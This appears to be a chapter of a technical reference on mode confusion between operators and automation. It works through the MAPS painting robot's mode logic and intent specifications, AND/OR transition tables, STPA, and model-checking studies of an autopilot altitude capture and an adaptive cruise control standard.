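The specification by Navarro and colleagues keeps apart the three kinds of mode that the groundskeeper's painting robot had. The supervisory mode is either Computer, in which MAPS obeys the planner, or Operator, in which it obeys the joystick. There are four control modes:

| Control mode | What MAPS does |
|---|---|
| Initialization | Prepares the other subsystems, once, at start-up; accepts no motion commands |
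| Computer | Drives the planner's route, one segment at a time |
| Operator | Drives as the joystick directs |
| Safety | Stops the robot, prevents further motion and offers recovery procedures |

Nine more variables record the state of the equipment and the robot's surroundings, such as whether the stabilizer legs are deployed and which zone of the hangar the robot is in.

Two names appear in both the supervisory and control mode lists, so a panel designer could confuse the modes. At least two of the eight possible combinations of supervisory and control modes make no sense, such as a planner in command of a controller that is following the joystick. In Safety mode, a display that showed only "Operator" would correctly show who has command but would not explain why the robot does not move.

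MAPS defaults to Operator mode after initialization and after it recovers from any temporary shutdown or block on movement. Navarro and colleagues explain that this is because only a person can make high-level decisions, such as whether the hangar is free of obstacles or whether MAPS has fully recovered from an error.

This default suits a machine with a planner, because a plan can go out of date during a stop. In Operator mode the robot stands still until somebody decides what to do. But the default also causes an indirect mode change. An operator who restarts the robot in the middle of an automatic job may wait for the planner to continue, even though the planner no longer has command.

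A default can do much more harm if the machine keeps producing plausible output. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, describes a friendly-fire accident at Kandahar in 2001. Changing the battery reset a satellite positioning unit to its navigation mode, which replaced the target's coordinates with the unit's own. Such a unit gives its user a valid position in either mode, whereas the Tessellator's operator can at least see that the robot is not moving.

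Navarro and colleagues also require every state variable to include "Unknown" among its possible values. A variable has this value at start-up and returns to it after an interruption or when an expected input doesn't arrive. They think that assuming a computer's model is always up to date is a very common error in requirements and often contributes to accidents. The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* had this flaw and treated the receiver's estimates as satellite positions.

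The value "Unknown" also covers a restart after workers have retracted the legs by hand. MAPS would start with the legs "Unknown" and could not enable the arm, because the constraint requires the legs to be deployed. This works only if the value "Deployed" comes from a sensor that detects when the legs have locked in place. If it comes from the command to the leg motors, MAPS will change "Unknown" to "Deployed" as soon as it commands the legs to extend, even if a leg is blocked.

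### A reason beside every rule

The document gives the reason for the default because Navarro and colleagues wrote it as an intent specification, a format that links each rule to its purpose. The format's seven levels, from top to bottom, are project plans, system goals and hazards, design principles, an exact description of inputs and outputs, software design, code and hardware, and records from operation. The MAPS example covers only the three levels from goals to inputs and outputs. From a rule, a reader can follow links up to why it exists or down to how the design carries it out.

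For example, the MAPS design principles require a position reading before and after each segment of a route. An operator who sees the robot stop between segments might think it has broken down, and an engineer in a hurry might want to remove the pauses. The specification links the rule up to the assumption that the base must be stationary during a reading, because the scanner's calculations cannot correct for the robot's motion. If NASA later bought a scanner that worked on the move, engineers could follow the same links down to the rules that were no longer necessary.

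An intent specification can record the reason for a mode in the same way. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Stringfellow Herring and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a simple planetary lander. The accident to prevent is damage to the spacecraft, and the hazard is touching the surface at more than 10 metres per second. The specification links this hazard to a constraint on landing speed, and that constraint to a mode change. If the sensor detects a vertical speed above 10 metres per second, the craft enters "Landing Contingency Mode".

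The links record why that mode exists, but they do not show that its transition condition is right. As printed, the condition does not include height, so a lander falling at 12 metres per second would change mode even if it had plenty of time to slow down.

Links can also expose gaps. The MAPS entry for an unstable base lists three causes: legs not deployed while the arm is extended, legs retracted while the arm is extended, and a fall while the robot crosses a cover. It links to the two constraints on legs and arm, so a reviewer who follows the links can see that neither addresses the third cause. The links also need checking, because the requirement for automatic scanner readings points to two rules whose numbers appear to have an extra digit.

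According to *Safety-Driven Model-Based System Engineering Methodology Part I* (Stringfellow Herring, Owens and colleagues, 2007), an intent specification contains the same information as ordinary project documents, arranged differently. That may be true of a project that already writes down its reasons, but where engineers keep the reasons in their heads, somebody has to do the extra work of recording them. The benefit comes later, when an assumption changes and the team needs to know which parts of the design relied on it.

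### Reading an AND/OR table

On the level for inputs and outputs, Navarro and colleagues wrote the rules in SpecTRM-RL, a formal language designed so that engineers could read it after five to ten minutes of training. It expresses conditions as AND/OR tables. Each row is a statement, and each column marks every statement with "T" if it must be true, "F" if it must be false, or an asterisk if it doesn't matter. The condition holds if all the rows match in at least one column.

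The published example is a command that initializes the laser scanner. "Valid" means that MAPS should send the command, and "Invalid" means that it should not. Navarro and colleagues print a separate table for each value, and this one puts them side by side:

| Statement | Valid, 1 | Valid, 2 | Invalid, 1 | Invalid, 2 | Invalid, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS is in Initialization mode | T | * | F | F | F |
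| MAPS is in Safety mode | * | T | F | * | * |
| The scanner is in the Failure state | * | T | * | F | * |
| MAPS is ready to initiate recovery | * | T | * | * | F |

In words, MAPS sends the command during initialization. It also sends it in Safety mode if the scanner has failed and recovery can begin.

A good pair of definitions should cover every case and never conflict. Four statements can be true or false in 16 combinations. In eight of these, MAPS is in Initialization mode, so the first Valid column holds and every Invalid column fails. The other eight are:

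| Safety mode | Scanner failed | Ready to recover | Valid? | Invalid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | Yes | No |
| T | T | F | No | Yes |
| T | F | T | No | Yes |
| T | F | F | No | Yes |
| F | T | T | No | Yes |
| F | T | F | No | Yes |
| F | F | T | No | Yes |
| F | F | F | No | Yes |

Every row has exactly one "Yes", so the definitions are complete and consistent. Algebra gives the same result. If $I$, $S$, $F$ and $R$ stand for the four statements in order, then

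$$\text{Valid} = I \lor (S \land F \land R),$$

$$\text{Invalid} = \lnot I \land (\lnot S \lor \lnot F \lor \lnot R) = \lnot\,\text{Valid}.$$

Navarro and colleagues have a tool that checks whether a specification is deterministic, which they explain as having only one column true at a time. Their example does not literally fit this description. When the robot is driving normally with a working scanner and has nothing to recover from, all three Invalid columns are true at once. This is harmless because all three give the same answer. The important requirement is that a Valid column and an Invalid column are never true together.

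Two definitions can pass this check and still be wrong for the machine. For example, if the scanner stops sending messages during a job, its state becomes Unknown rather than Failure. The third statement is then false even after MAPS enters Safety mode, so MAPS does not send the command that might revive the scanner. Another rule could prevent this by changing Unknown to Failure. The printed command does so when the scanner fails to acknowledge a request, but that requires MAPS to have already sent one.

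The example is also unfinished. The scanner must acknowledge the command within "x" seconds and report its status within "y" seconds, but neither x nor y has a value. The entry for hazardous values is blank. Because the language has a place for these items, a reviewer can see that they are missing.

AND/OR tables also help reviewers find indirect mode changes. Stringfellow Herring and colleagues give a table for a spacecraft camera that can enter its Idle mode in three ways, one per column. Two of the columns require a command. In the third, the camera goes idle because it has been ready for at least ten seconds and has power. A reviewer looking for mode changes that could surprise an operator can start with the columns that require no command.

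### A transition table for the handover

Navarro and colleagues print no conditions for passing between Computer and Operator mode. The two tables below are this reference's own illustration, built from their state names and design rules, and are not part of the MAPS design. A first draft might look like this:

| Statement | Computer to Operator | Operator to Computer |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has selected the new mode | T | T |
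| Initialization is complete | T | T |
| The control mode is Safety | F | F |
| The joystick is centred | T | T |
| The dead-man switch is pressed | T | T |
| The planner is in its Normal state | * | T |
| The planner has sent a route since the operator last had control | * | T |

The robot can move only while the operator holds down a dead-man switch. The specification calls the switch's two positions "Pressed" and "Depressed". "Depressed" presumably means released, although in ordinary English the two words mean the same thing. The last row of the draft keeps the robot from resuming an outdated plan.

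The draft fails when the operator selects Operator mode with the joystick deflected. Suppose the planner is driving the robot towards a work stand. The operator pushes the joystick to the left and selects Operator mode. Because the joystick is off centre, MAPS rejects the change and keeps following the planner. The operator now believes that she is steering, and the robot drives on into the stand. Deleting the row would solve this problem, but a joystick caught on a sleeve would then move the robot the moment the mode changed. It would be safer to change the mode at once, stop the robot, and ignore the joystick until it has returned to the centre. The design assumes that the motor controller can stop the robot within 0.2 seconds of a command.

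The draft has a different gap when the planner fails. In Operator mode, it correctly prevents the operator from handing over to a planner that isn't working. But in Computer mode, it has no column for a planner that fails halfway along a route, so the planner keeps command and the robot may continue with the segments it has already received. MAPS should enter Safety mode whenever the planner is supposed to be in command and its state is anything but Normal. A condition that named only Failure would miss a planner that had gone silent, because its state would be Unknown.

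The third test is a released dead-man switch. The MAPS design requires a rapid stop when the operator lets go, and the default then gives her command once the robot has recovered. The draft doesn't allow that transfer, because it changes mode only when she selects a new one. The two papers also conflict here. Dulac and Leveson's rule for Computer mode makes exceptions only for an emergency stop and an explicit change to Operator mode. Letting go of the switch is also an operator input, so MAPS would have to ignore it unless the designers count it as an emergency stop, which they should do explicitly.

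The corrected table has two ways to leave Computer mode:

| Statement | Operator to Computer | Computer to Operator, on command | Computer to Operator, after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has selected Computer mode | T | * | * |
| The operator has selected Operator mode | * | T | * |
| Initialization is complete | T | T | T |
| The control mode is Safety | F | F | T |
| Recovery is complete | * | * | T |
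| The joystick is centred | T | * | * |
| The dead-man switch is pressed | T | * | * |
| The planner is in its Normal state | T | * | * |
| The planner has sent a route since the operator last had control | T | * | * |

It needs two accompanying rules. First, MAPS enters Safety mode if the dead-man switch is in any state other than Pressed, or if the planner has command and is in any state other than Normal. Second, whenever command passes to the operator, the robot stops and ignores the joystick until the operator has centred it once.

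With these changes, the robot stops when the operator grabs the joystick, and she can then steer it. It also stops if the planner fails, and control then passes to her. If she releases the dead-man switch and presses it again, she may wrongly expect the planner to resume. This mistake only wastes time, because the robot waits for her.

Any mode change in the last column happens without a command from the operator, so it is indirect and the panel has to announce it. In this table, moving the joystick never changes the mode. A nudge therefore can't release a mode, as one released altitude hold on Eastern 401, and the operator doesn't face the uncertainty at Nagoya about what a push would do. However, an operator who wants control has to perform a separate action to get it.

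These three tests changed one thing at a time. A planner might also fail just as the operator selects a mode, or while a leg is blocked. Engineers use model checking to search for such combinations.

### Does an ignored joystick cause a new surprise?

Ignoring the operator's inputs limits her authority, which is one of the six features Leveson and colleagues linked to mode confusion. But if she knows about the rule and knows that the planner has command, the rule passes Bredereke and Lankenau's test.

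If she wrongly believes she has command, the inactive joystick may help her notice the mistake. Unlike the ground robot that Dehais and colleagues used, the Tessellator would not respond to her first push, so she would have a reason to look at the panel.

A joystick may not respond for many reasons. MAPS may still be initializing, the planner may have command, MAPS may be in Safety mode, or the joystick may have failed. Under the corrected transition table, it may also not respond because the operator has not centred it yet. Each cause calls for a different response. When *Watchkeeper* did not react to an abort command, its pilot cut the engine two seconds later. A Tessellator operator who concluded that the robot was out of control might press the emergency stop, which would be safe but could interrupt a tile injection.

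A wrong mode can also go unnoticed while a machine is standing still. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021), in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*, analysed a factory robot much like the Tessellator, with a heavy-duty arm on a mobile base. The base has three modes. It drives by itself between tasks, stays put while a worker guides the arm by hand, or follows the worker sideways along a wall during drilling. During a safety stop, the base stands still in every mode, so the worker can't tell that the mode is wrong until the stop ends, when the base may move unexpectedly.

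Adriaensen and colleagues concluded that the safety stop and every mode need unambiguous feedback. They suggested an arm that moves freely when the base is meant to stand still and locks during a safety stop, so that the worker can feel the difference. They also wanted any warning light placed at the handles, because a worker has his back to the base while drilling. Their study analysed a design on paper, so it does not show whether workers would notice the locked arm or understand what it meant.

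The same idea could work for ignored inputs. If the operator pushed the joystick in Computer mode, MAPS could play a short sound and show a message such as "Planner has command: press OPERATOR to take over". The rule would still protect her from accidental commands, and she would learn why nothing had happened and what to do about it. She might miss the message if she was watching the robot, so a vibration in the joystick might be better.

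### Aiming the analysis at mode confusion

Dulac and Leveson found the problem with the operator's retraction command while looking for ways the robot could tip over. Analysts can also look for mode confusion directly. Bishop and colleagues adapted STPA to do this and demonstrated it on the Boeing 777 autopilot. They argue that STPA makes analysts write down each controller's process model, which lets them find where a person's model could become wrong and derive requirements to prevent it.

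The diagram used in Basnight (2025), *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, shows the sources from which the person and the automation update their models. The automation's sources are sensors, the person's inputs and its own previous commands. The analyst can ask what happens if each source is wrong or missing. The Tessellator's blocked leg is an example involving previous commands, since the controller's model was wrong because it relied on its own command to the motor.

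Basnight also reports a finer division of modes from Leveson, which includes display modes as well as supervisory, control and equipment modes. Display modes determine what information the screen shows. On the Tessellator, an operator who had opened a page of scanner data might not see that command had changed, even if another page showed the change correctly.

Basnight's own subject is the tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Pilots usually train on either helicopters or aeroplanes, and the controls do different things in each. She analysed two V-22 Osprey accidents and then applied STPA to a tiltrotor design to derive recommendations. In one accident, in December 2000, a hydraulic leak set off warnings and the crew pressed a reset button, as their manuals advised. Each press made the flight computer change the angle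 of the rotor blades and the thrust. The crew pressed it nine times, and the aircraft crashed from 1,600 feet.

Basnight classifies this as mode confusion. It fits the broad definition, because the crew did not understand what the reset did, but she gives no clear evidence that they were wrong about which mode was active. The case still shows why an analyst should study the command as well as the mode display, since a better label for the current mode would not have shown the crew what the next press would do.

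Owens and colleagues later combined intent specifications with STPA to design the antenna for a hypothetical mission to an outer planet. The early hazard analysis led them to choose an option with fewer interactions between the spacecraft's pointing functions. According to Navarro and colleagues, engineers had already tried SpecTRM-RL on a real flight management system and an upgrade to an air traffic control system.

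Most of this work comes from Leveson and her colleagues or students, and Adriaensen and colleagues are the main exception here. The examples show that people trained in the method can apply it to different kinds of machines. They don't show that the method finds more mode problems than an equally careful review by another method, or that operators of the resulting designs make fewer errors. To find that out, researchers could give two teams the same design, have only one use STPA, and test both revised designs with operators.

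### Scenarios that nobody lists

Harel objects that STPA relies on engineers to identify most of the hazardous scenarios, and the constraints against them, during design. He argues that this no longer works for systems whose software adapts and whose surroundings keep changing, and that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The number is large even for the Tessellator, whose nine state variables in MAPS have three to six values each and give 540,000 combinations, not counting the modes.

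An analyst using STPA starts from a hazard and so does not go through them all. The problem with the legs, for example, depends mainly on the states of the legs and arm and on who has command. But this narrowing relies on the analyst's imagination. Dulac and Leveson covered one hazard of seven and wrote that their analysis was "nowhere near exhaustive". Their list of exceptions to the rule on operator inputs left out the dead-man switch, which has much more to do with collisions than with the legs. Stringfellow Herring and colleagues say that engineers use their judgement to decide when a design is "safe and complete enough", so the method has no rule for when to stop.

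Harel instead proposes checking the assumptions while the system is running. His method, system-theoretic process design, makes the current scenario an explicit variable that all the components share. If a component's mode does not fit the scenario, the system suspends normal operation until the two match again. Harel accepts that this makes the analysis considerably more complex. He supports his case with past accidents, which are better evidence that the problem exists than that his method solves it.

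The two approaches differ less than he suggests. MAPS already checks some assumptions during operation, since it sets a variable to Unknown when messages stop and measures the robot's position before each segment of a route. The designers had to decide in advance which assumptions to check, as they would with Harel's scenarios. Run-time checks are particularly useful with a planner, because nobody can examine every route beforehand. But they compare only the records held by the machine's components, not the operator's mental model. If every component records the planner as in command but the operator thinks she is, the checks will detect nothing wrong until she does something that doesn't fit the mode.

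## Searching the mode logic for errors by computer

Model checking automatically searches all the sequences of events in a transition table, while an engineer testing the table by hand can follow only a few. The engineer describes the machine as a set of states and events and writes down a property that should always hold. A program then tries every event in every state the machine can reach. If a state breaks the property, the program prints the events that led to it.

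The errors a search finds depend on the property it checks. Some researchers check whether the machine matches a model of what its operator believes. Others use no model of the operator and search for design features that have confused people before, such as indirect mode changes. Researchers can also start from the machine and calculate the least information an operator needs from the display.

### A climb that did not stop

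One of the altitude deviations in Palmer's simulator study has become a test case for these methods. The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the selected altitude. He then selected vertical speed mode with a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute.

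At 4,000 feet he pressed the button for another climbing mode, which holds airspeed constant. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP, the mode that flies a smooth curve onto the selected altitude. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. But the autopilot had disarmed the capture when it entered ALT CAP, so it would no longer stop the climb at the selected altitude.

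As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly. Researchers call the event "kill-the-capture".

The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and he had unknowingly cancelled it. When the autopilot entered ALT CAP, the window that showed armed modes went from "ALT" to blank, but nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second. He had more time afterwards, since the last 900 feet or so would have taken about 14 seconds at the new rate of climb. The blank window was still the only sign that the aircraft would not level off.

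### An autopilot with two variables

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables to find out whether a computer could have predicted this surprise. One is the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs or descends and can be vertical speed, airspeed, altitude hold or ALT CAP. The other records whether the capture is armed. He left out the altitude itself and kept only two events, the aircraft nearing the selected altitude and the aircraft reaching it.

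A third variable, "ideal capture", represents the pilot's mental model. Rushby assumed that pilots think the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and the capture limits the climb. In this model, once the capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The pilot may know that ALT CAP exists but thinks of it as a detail of how the capture works.

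| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Changes to the selected mode | No change | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | No change | Switches on or off | Switches on or off |
| Aircraft comes near the selected altitude | ALT CAP, if the capture was armed | Off | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Altitude hold, if in ALT CAP or if the capture was armed | Off | Off |

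The real autopilot will level off if the capture is armed or if it is already in ALT CAP. The pilot expects it to level off if the ideal capture is on. The two agree as long as

$$\text{ideal capture} = (\text{capture armed} \lor \text{pitch mode} = \text{ALT CAP}).$$

This is the invariant, the property that must hold in every reachable state. It is stricter than Bredereke and Lankenau's test, under which the mental model may include behavior that the machine never shows.

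Rushby gave the three variables and the invariant to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a search program from Stanford University. In 0.24 seconds, on a computer from the late 1990s, it found this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | Off | Holds |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | On | Holds |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | ALT CAP | No | On | Holds |
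| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | On | Broken |

These are the steps that caught out the captain. The problem is hard to see because, in the third row, the capture is already disarmed but the pilot's expectation is still correct, since the aircraft is levelling off. The expectation becomes false only when the pilot touches the wheel.

Engineers usually write properties for a model checker in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "if this happens, that will eventually happen". Rushby found it a poor fit for mental models. The statement "if the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft will eventually hold that altitude" needs an exception for a pilot who disarms the capture, which is awkward to express. The model would also need some account of how an aircraft climbs. Rushby instead ran the mental model as a second machine beside the first and used the invariant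 only to compare them.

### Repairs that cause new surprises

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already analysed the event without an automatic search. They wrote a formal specification of the relevant part of the autopilot and read through it for features on Leveson's list, particularly indirect mode changes. They found the automatic change to ALT CAP and its side effect on the capture. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold.

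Rushby put this repair into his model and ran the search again, then kept changing the design until Murφ found nothing more:

| Change to the autopilot | Next sequence that broke the invariant |
|---|---|
| The capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold | The pilot arms the capture and selects altitude hold on the way up; the capture is now off, but the pilot believes it is still armed |
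| Altitude hold suspends the capture without disarming it | The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel; the aircraft levels off anyway |
| The capture button has no effect in ALT CAP | None |

Leveson and Palmer's specification also contained the first of these new problems, which they had not reported. They had warned, however, that their repair might conflict with other design goals, and they thought the autopilot might need a delay to keep it from switching rapidly back and forth between modes. Rushby's final design could switch this way. If the pilot turns the vertical speed wheel in ALT CAP, the capture stays armed and the aircraft is still near the altitude, so the autopilot can return to ALT CAP at once. The invariant holds throughout, but the pilot might wonder why the wheel does not work.

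The final search covered only seven states, few enough to check by hand. Six are the three pitch modes (vertical speed, airspeed and altitude hold), each with the capture armed or unarmed. The seventh is ALT CAP with the capture armed. Six events in seven states make 42 cases, but the button has no effect in ALT CAP, which leaves 41 and matches the count in Murφ's output.

This clean result is weaker than it looks because the last repair changed the mental model as well as the autopilot. In Rushby's final version, pressing the capture button in ALT CAP changes neither the real capture nor the ideal one, so the pilot must know that the button does nothing there. The original mental model did not mention ALT CAP, so a pilot who still had it would press the button, believe the capture was off, and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off.

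The other detail is that altitude hold does not work as Rushby intended. He wanted it to suspend the capture until the pilot chose a climbing mode again, but under his rules an aircraft in altitude hold with the capture armed will still switch to ALT CAP if it comes near the selected altitude. A pilot who pressed altitude hold just below 5,000 feet might then find the aircraft climbing again. Murφ did not report this because the aircraft will still level off at the selected altitude, which is all the invariant covers.

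### A pilot who forgets

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event, "whoops", that can switch the ideal capture to the wrong value at any time. The invariant then failed in many ways. He next added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, which the pilot checks before every action to correct any false belief. He also relaxed the invariant, so that the pilot's belief had to match the actual state only after each of the pilot's actions, when a false belief would lead to a surprise. With these changes, Murφ found no errors.

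This shows how an engineer can test a display before building it, but the modelled pilot is very careful. In Boeing's research, pilots missed 30 to 40% of highlighted mode changes. The model also treats looking at the light and turning the wheel as a single step, so the mode can't change in between. On the simulated flight, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel.

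The same assumption would hide the kill-the-capture surprise if it were applied to the original autopilot. The window for armed modes already worked like Rushby's light. It went blank before the captain touched the wheel, so the modelled pilot would have seen that the capture was off and expected the aircraft to keep climbing. A check that makes this assumption therefore can't reveal problems that occur because people don't read the display.

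Rushby's model may also differ from the real aircraft. He wrote that he had no idea whether it accurately represented the autopilot of the MD-88, the aircraft in Palmer's scenario. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes the same family of aircraft differently, with one climbing mode that levels off at the selected altitude and a vertical speed mode that does not. In Palmer's account, leveling off depends on whether the capture is armed. An engineer would need the manufacturer's own logic to draw conclusions about the aircraft.

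Palmer (1999) also used Murφ to analyze an automation surprise, in *Murphi busts an altitude*. The method is fast once the model exists. Each of Rushby's searches took no more than a quarter of a second, and each change to the design took only minutes.

### Searching for patterns without a pilot

Rushby had to invent a model of the pilot, and another analyst might have invented a different one. Engineers at NASA and Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics, avoided needing such a model by searching the mode logic of a business jet's flight guidance system directly for items on Leveson's list. Their example combined features of several real systems but did not describe any aircraft in service.

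Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, used a theorem prover, a program that helps an engineer prove statements about a design. They gave it statements they expected to be false. One was that the mode never changes without input from the crew. The proof failed, and what the program could not prove was a list of the conditions under which an indirect mode change occurs. For example, if the aircraft exceeded its speed limit while the flight director was off, the system turned the flight director on and activated two modes by itself. (The flight director displays steering guidance to the pilots.)

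They looked for ignored inputs the same way, by trying to prove that every crew input changes a mode. One printed result describes a pilot turning the vertical speed wheel while vertical speed mode is already active. Nothing is wrong with this, since the pilot is only choosing a new rate. But the explanation beside the result mistakenly names two different active modes, roll and pitch. If the specialists who wrote the proof can make mistakes when they translate its output into English, a pilot or a human factors expert reviewing it will need help.

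Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, tried three model checkers on a similar flight guidance system. Its mode logic had 242 reachable states and responded to 14 events, which gives 3,388 transitions. They checked about 30 properties. One model checker took just over half a second, and the other two took less than two seconds each.

To find ignored inputs, they first claimed that the system ignored no crew input. The program returned a counterexample, a sequence of events that made the claim false. They added that case to a list of known exceptions and ran the search again, repeating this until the program found no more. The searches showed that the earlier work with the theorem prover had wrongly counted some harmless situations as sources of mode confusion. They thought a counterexample was easier to understand than what was left of a failed proof.

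Spin, one of the three tools, crashed on both false claims, although it saved the counterexamples first. It could also replay a counterexample step by step, which Lüttgen and Carreno found the quickest way to understand it. A NASA contractor had earlier tried to analyse a version of the system with Spin and failed because there were too many states to search. Lüttgen and Carreno suspected that the way the contractor wrote the model was a main cause. If so, whether a system is too large to check depends partly on how skilfully it is modelled.

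### Twenty-one ways into one mode

Joshi and colleagues used both kinds of tool on a later, similar specification. They were particularly interested in modes pilots rarely choose, because earlier research had found that confusion often occurs in unusual situations. A committee of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists picked three such modes. One was "roll", a default that becomes active when another mode ends, so a pilot never selects it directly.

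The researchers began with 19 known ways to enter roll mode and tried to prove that each one worked. Several proofs failed because the description had missed an exception. For example, pressing one mode switch led to roll mode only if nobody pressed the heading switch at the same time. The researchers then tried to prove that the list was complete and found two more ways. Neither was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had not been able to list every way.

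They also examined the switch that turns the flight director on and off. If the mode display is off, pressing the switch turns it on. If the display is already on, it stays on after the press when any of these conditions is true:

- The flight director on the pilot's own side was off before the press.
- The aircraft is flying too fast.
- The autopilot is engaged.
- The other pilot's flight director is on.

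Otherwise the display goes off. Joshi and colleagues then asked whether a pilot has enough information to predict the result. The first three conditions are visible on the pilot's own display or accompanied by an alarm, but the fourth appears only on the other pilot's screen. They call this a hidden mode, which changes how the machine responds but doesn't appear on the operator's display. They thought this one was probably harmless, but the procedure is still useful because an engineer can repeat it for every switch on the panel and find hidden modes without guessing where they are.

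Checking whether two different combinations of modes could produce the same display required the theorem prover, because the model checker's language could not express a comparison between any two states. In the specification, no two combinations produced the same display. The display is therefore unambiguous to a careful reader, but a pilot may still misread it or overlook a change.

The pattern search produces a list of features without indicating which will confuse anyone, and Joshi and colleagues expected engineers, pilots and human factors experts to review the list. Rushby's method identifies a specific surprise, but only for the kind of pilot he assumed.

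Pattern searches can also miss problems outside the mode logic. Butler and colleagues used a model that included which modes were active but not what the aircraft did in them. They point out that it could not have revealed a protection that was missing only in altitude acquisition mode, as on the A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994.

### An ambiguous standard for cruise control

Car makers often start from a published standard, so an ambiguity in the standard can end up in many different cars. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton checked the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control, a system that holds either a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. They modelled seven modes: off, standby, speed control, following, hold (stopped behind a stopped car), override (the driver is pressing the accelerator) and error.

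They turned four design flaws into properties. For three of these, they ran two copies of the cruise control side by side and searched for cases in which the copies started out alike and ended in different modes. The most basic property is determinism. If $m$ is the mode, $u$ the driver's input, $e$ the input from the surroundings, $v$ the system's internal variables and $m'$ the next mode, then

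$$(m_1=m_2)\land(u_1=u_2)\land(e_1=e_2)\land(v_1=v_2)\rightarrow(m_1'=m_2').$$

If this property fails, even a driver who knows everything about the car can't predict the next mode. Consistent behaviour is a stronger requirement because it replaces the internal variables with those the driver can see, which in this model is only the car's speed. Operator authority is stronger still, because the same input in the same mode must always have the same result, regardless of traffic. The fourth property forbids any mode change without input from the driver.

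Byrnes and Sturton then asked which violations could cause a crash. They wrote down what a sensible driver would do in each mode and simulated eight situations with one car ahead and another behind. In each, the confused driver acted on the wrong mode and corrected the mistake 1.5 seconds later. They counted a violation as dangerous if the confusion reduced the range of starting conditions from which the driver could avoid a collision.

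| Property broken | Dangerous violations | Other violations | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| Consistent behaviour | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| Operator authority | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| No mode change without driver input | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| All four | 62 | 54 | 116 |

The paper traces all 116 violations to seven ambiguities in the standard, two of which contributed to most of the violations. The standard did not specify what should happen when two events called for different modes (60 violations), and it allowed the car to leave hold automatically without giving the conditions (54). These counts overlap because a violation can have more than one cause. A table in the paper classes 25 of the 60 as dangerous, but the text says 32.

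The ambiguity about simultaneous events matters for any machine under shared control. If the driver presses cancel just as the car in front slows down, the driver's input should switch the system to standby, while the change in traffic should switch it to following mode. The standard did not specify which has priority. A driver who assumes the car is in following mode will not brake. Byrnes and Sturton recommend putting system errors first, then the driver's inputs, then everything else. A designer could write the same rule for a planner that fails just as its operator selects a new mode.

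Other ambiguities can be resolved by adding a sentence to the standard. For example, it did not specify which mode becomes active when the driver releases the accelerator after an override, and Byrnes and Sturton suggest returning to the previous mode. They leave three ambiguities for the display to resolve, including the automatic switching between speed control and following, because that switching is the product's purpose.

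The 116 violations are flaws in a document, not in any particular car. Each manufacturer has to resolve the ambiguities, so its own cars may be fully predictable to someone who knows its choices. The risk is greater for a driver who switches from one make to another. The count of 62 also depends on the simulation. The cars started only 4.5 metres apart at speeds of up to 40 metres per second, and at such distances almost any mistake is dangerous. But every confused driver in the simulation noticed the mistake after 1.5 seconds, and real drivers may take much longer.

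### The least a display must show

These searches all look for faults in a finished design. A more ambitious aim is to derive the display and the manual from the machine. Degani and Heymann (2000), in *Pilot autopilot interaction*, provided a basis for this by describing the machine, its display, the pilot's task and the pilot's model of the machine in one notation of states and transitions. They noted that more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems consists of logical statements, which suit such a description. In 2007 Heymann and Degani published an algorithm for generating interfaces automatically.

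The altitude capture shows what such a derivation involves. Suppose the pilot only needs to know whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude:

1. Sort the autopilot's states into two groups, those in which it will level off and those in which it won't.
2. Check each event. If it sends two states of the same group into different groups, a pilot who sees only the group can't predict the result, so split that group.
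3. Repeat until no group needs splitting. The display must distinguish the groups that remain, and the manual must describe how each event moves the autopilot between them.

In the original autopilot, the first grouping puts a climb with the capture armed together with ALT CAP, because the aircraft will level off in both. But selecting vertical speed keeps the limit in the armed climb and cancels it in ALT CAP, so the group has to be split. ALT CAP has to be split again because, in Rushby's model, pressing the capture button in that mode rearms the capture, and selecting vertical speed then no longer cancels the limit. The pilot therefore has to distinguish four conditions to predict whether the aircraft will level off.

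Rushby's repaired autopilot needs three conditions, because the capture button cancels the capture during the climb but has no effect in ALT CAP. If the button cancelled the capture in both cases and returned the aircraft to an ordinary climb, two conditions would be enough, and a single light could show them. A designer can count conditions to measure how much a design demands of its operator. Rushby similarly suggested treating a system as too complex if even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states.

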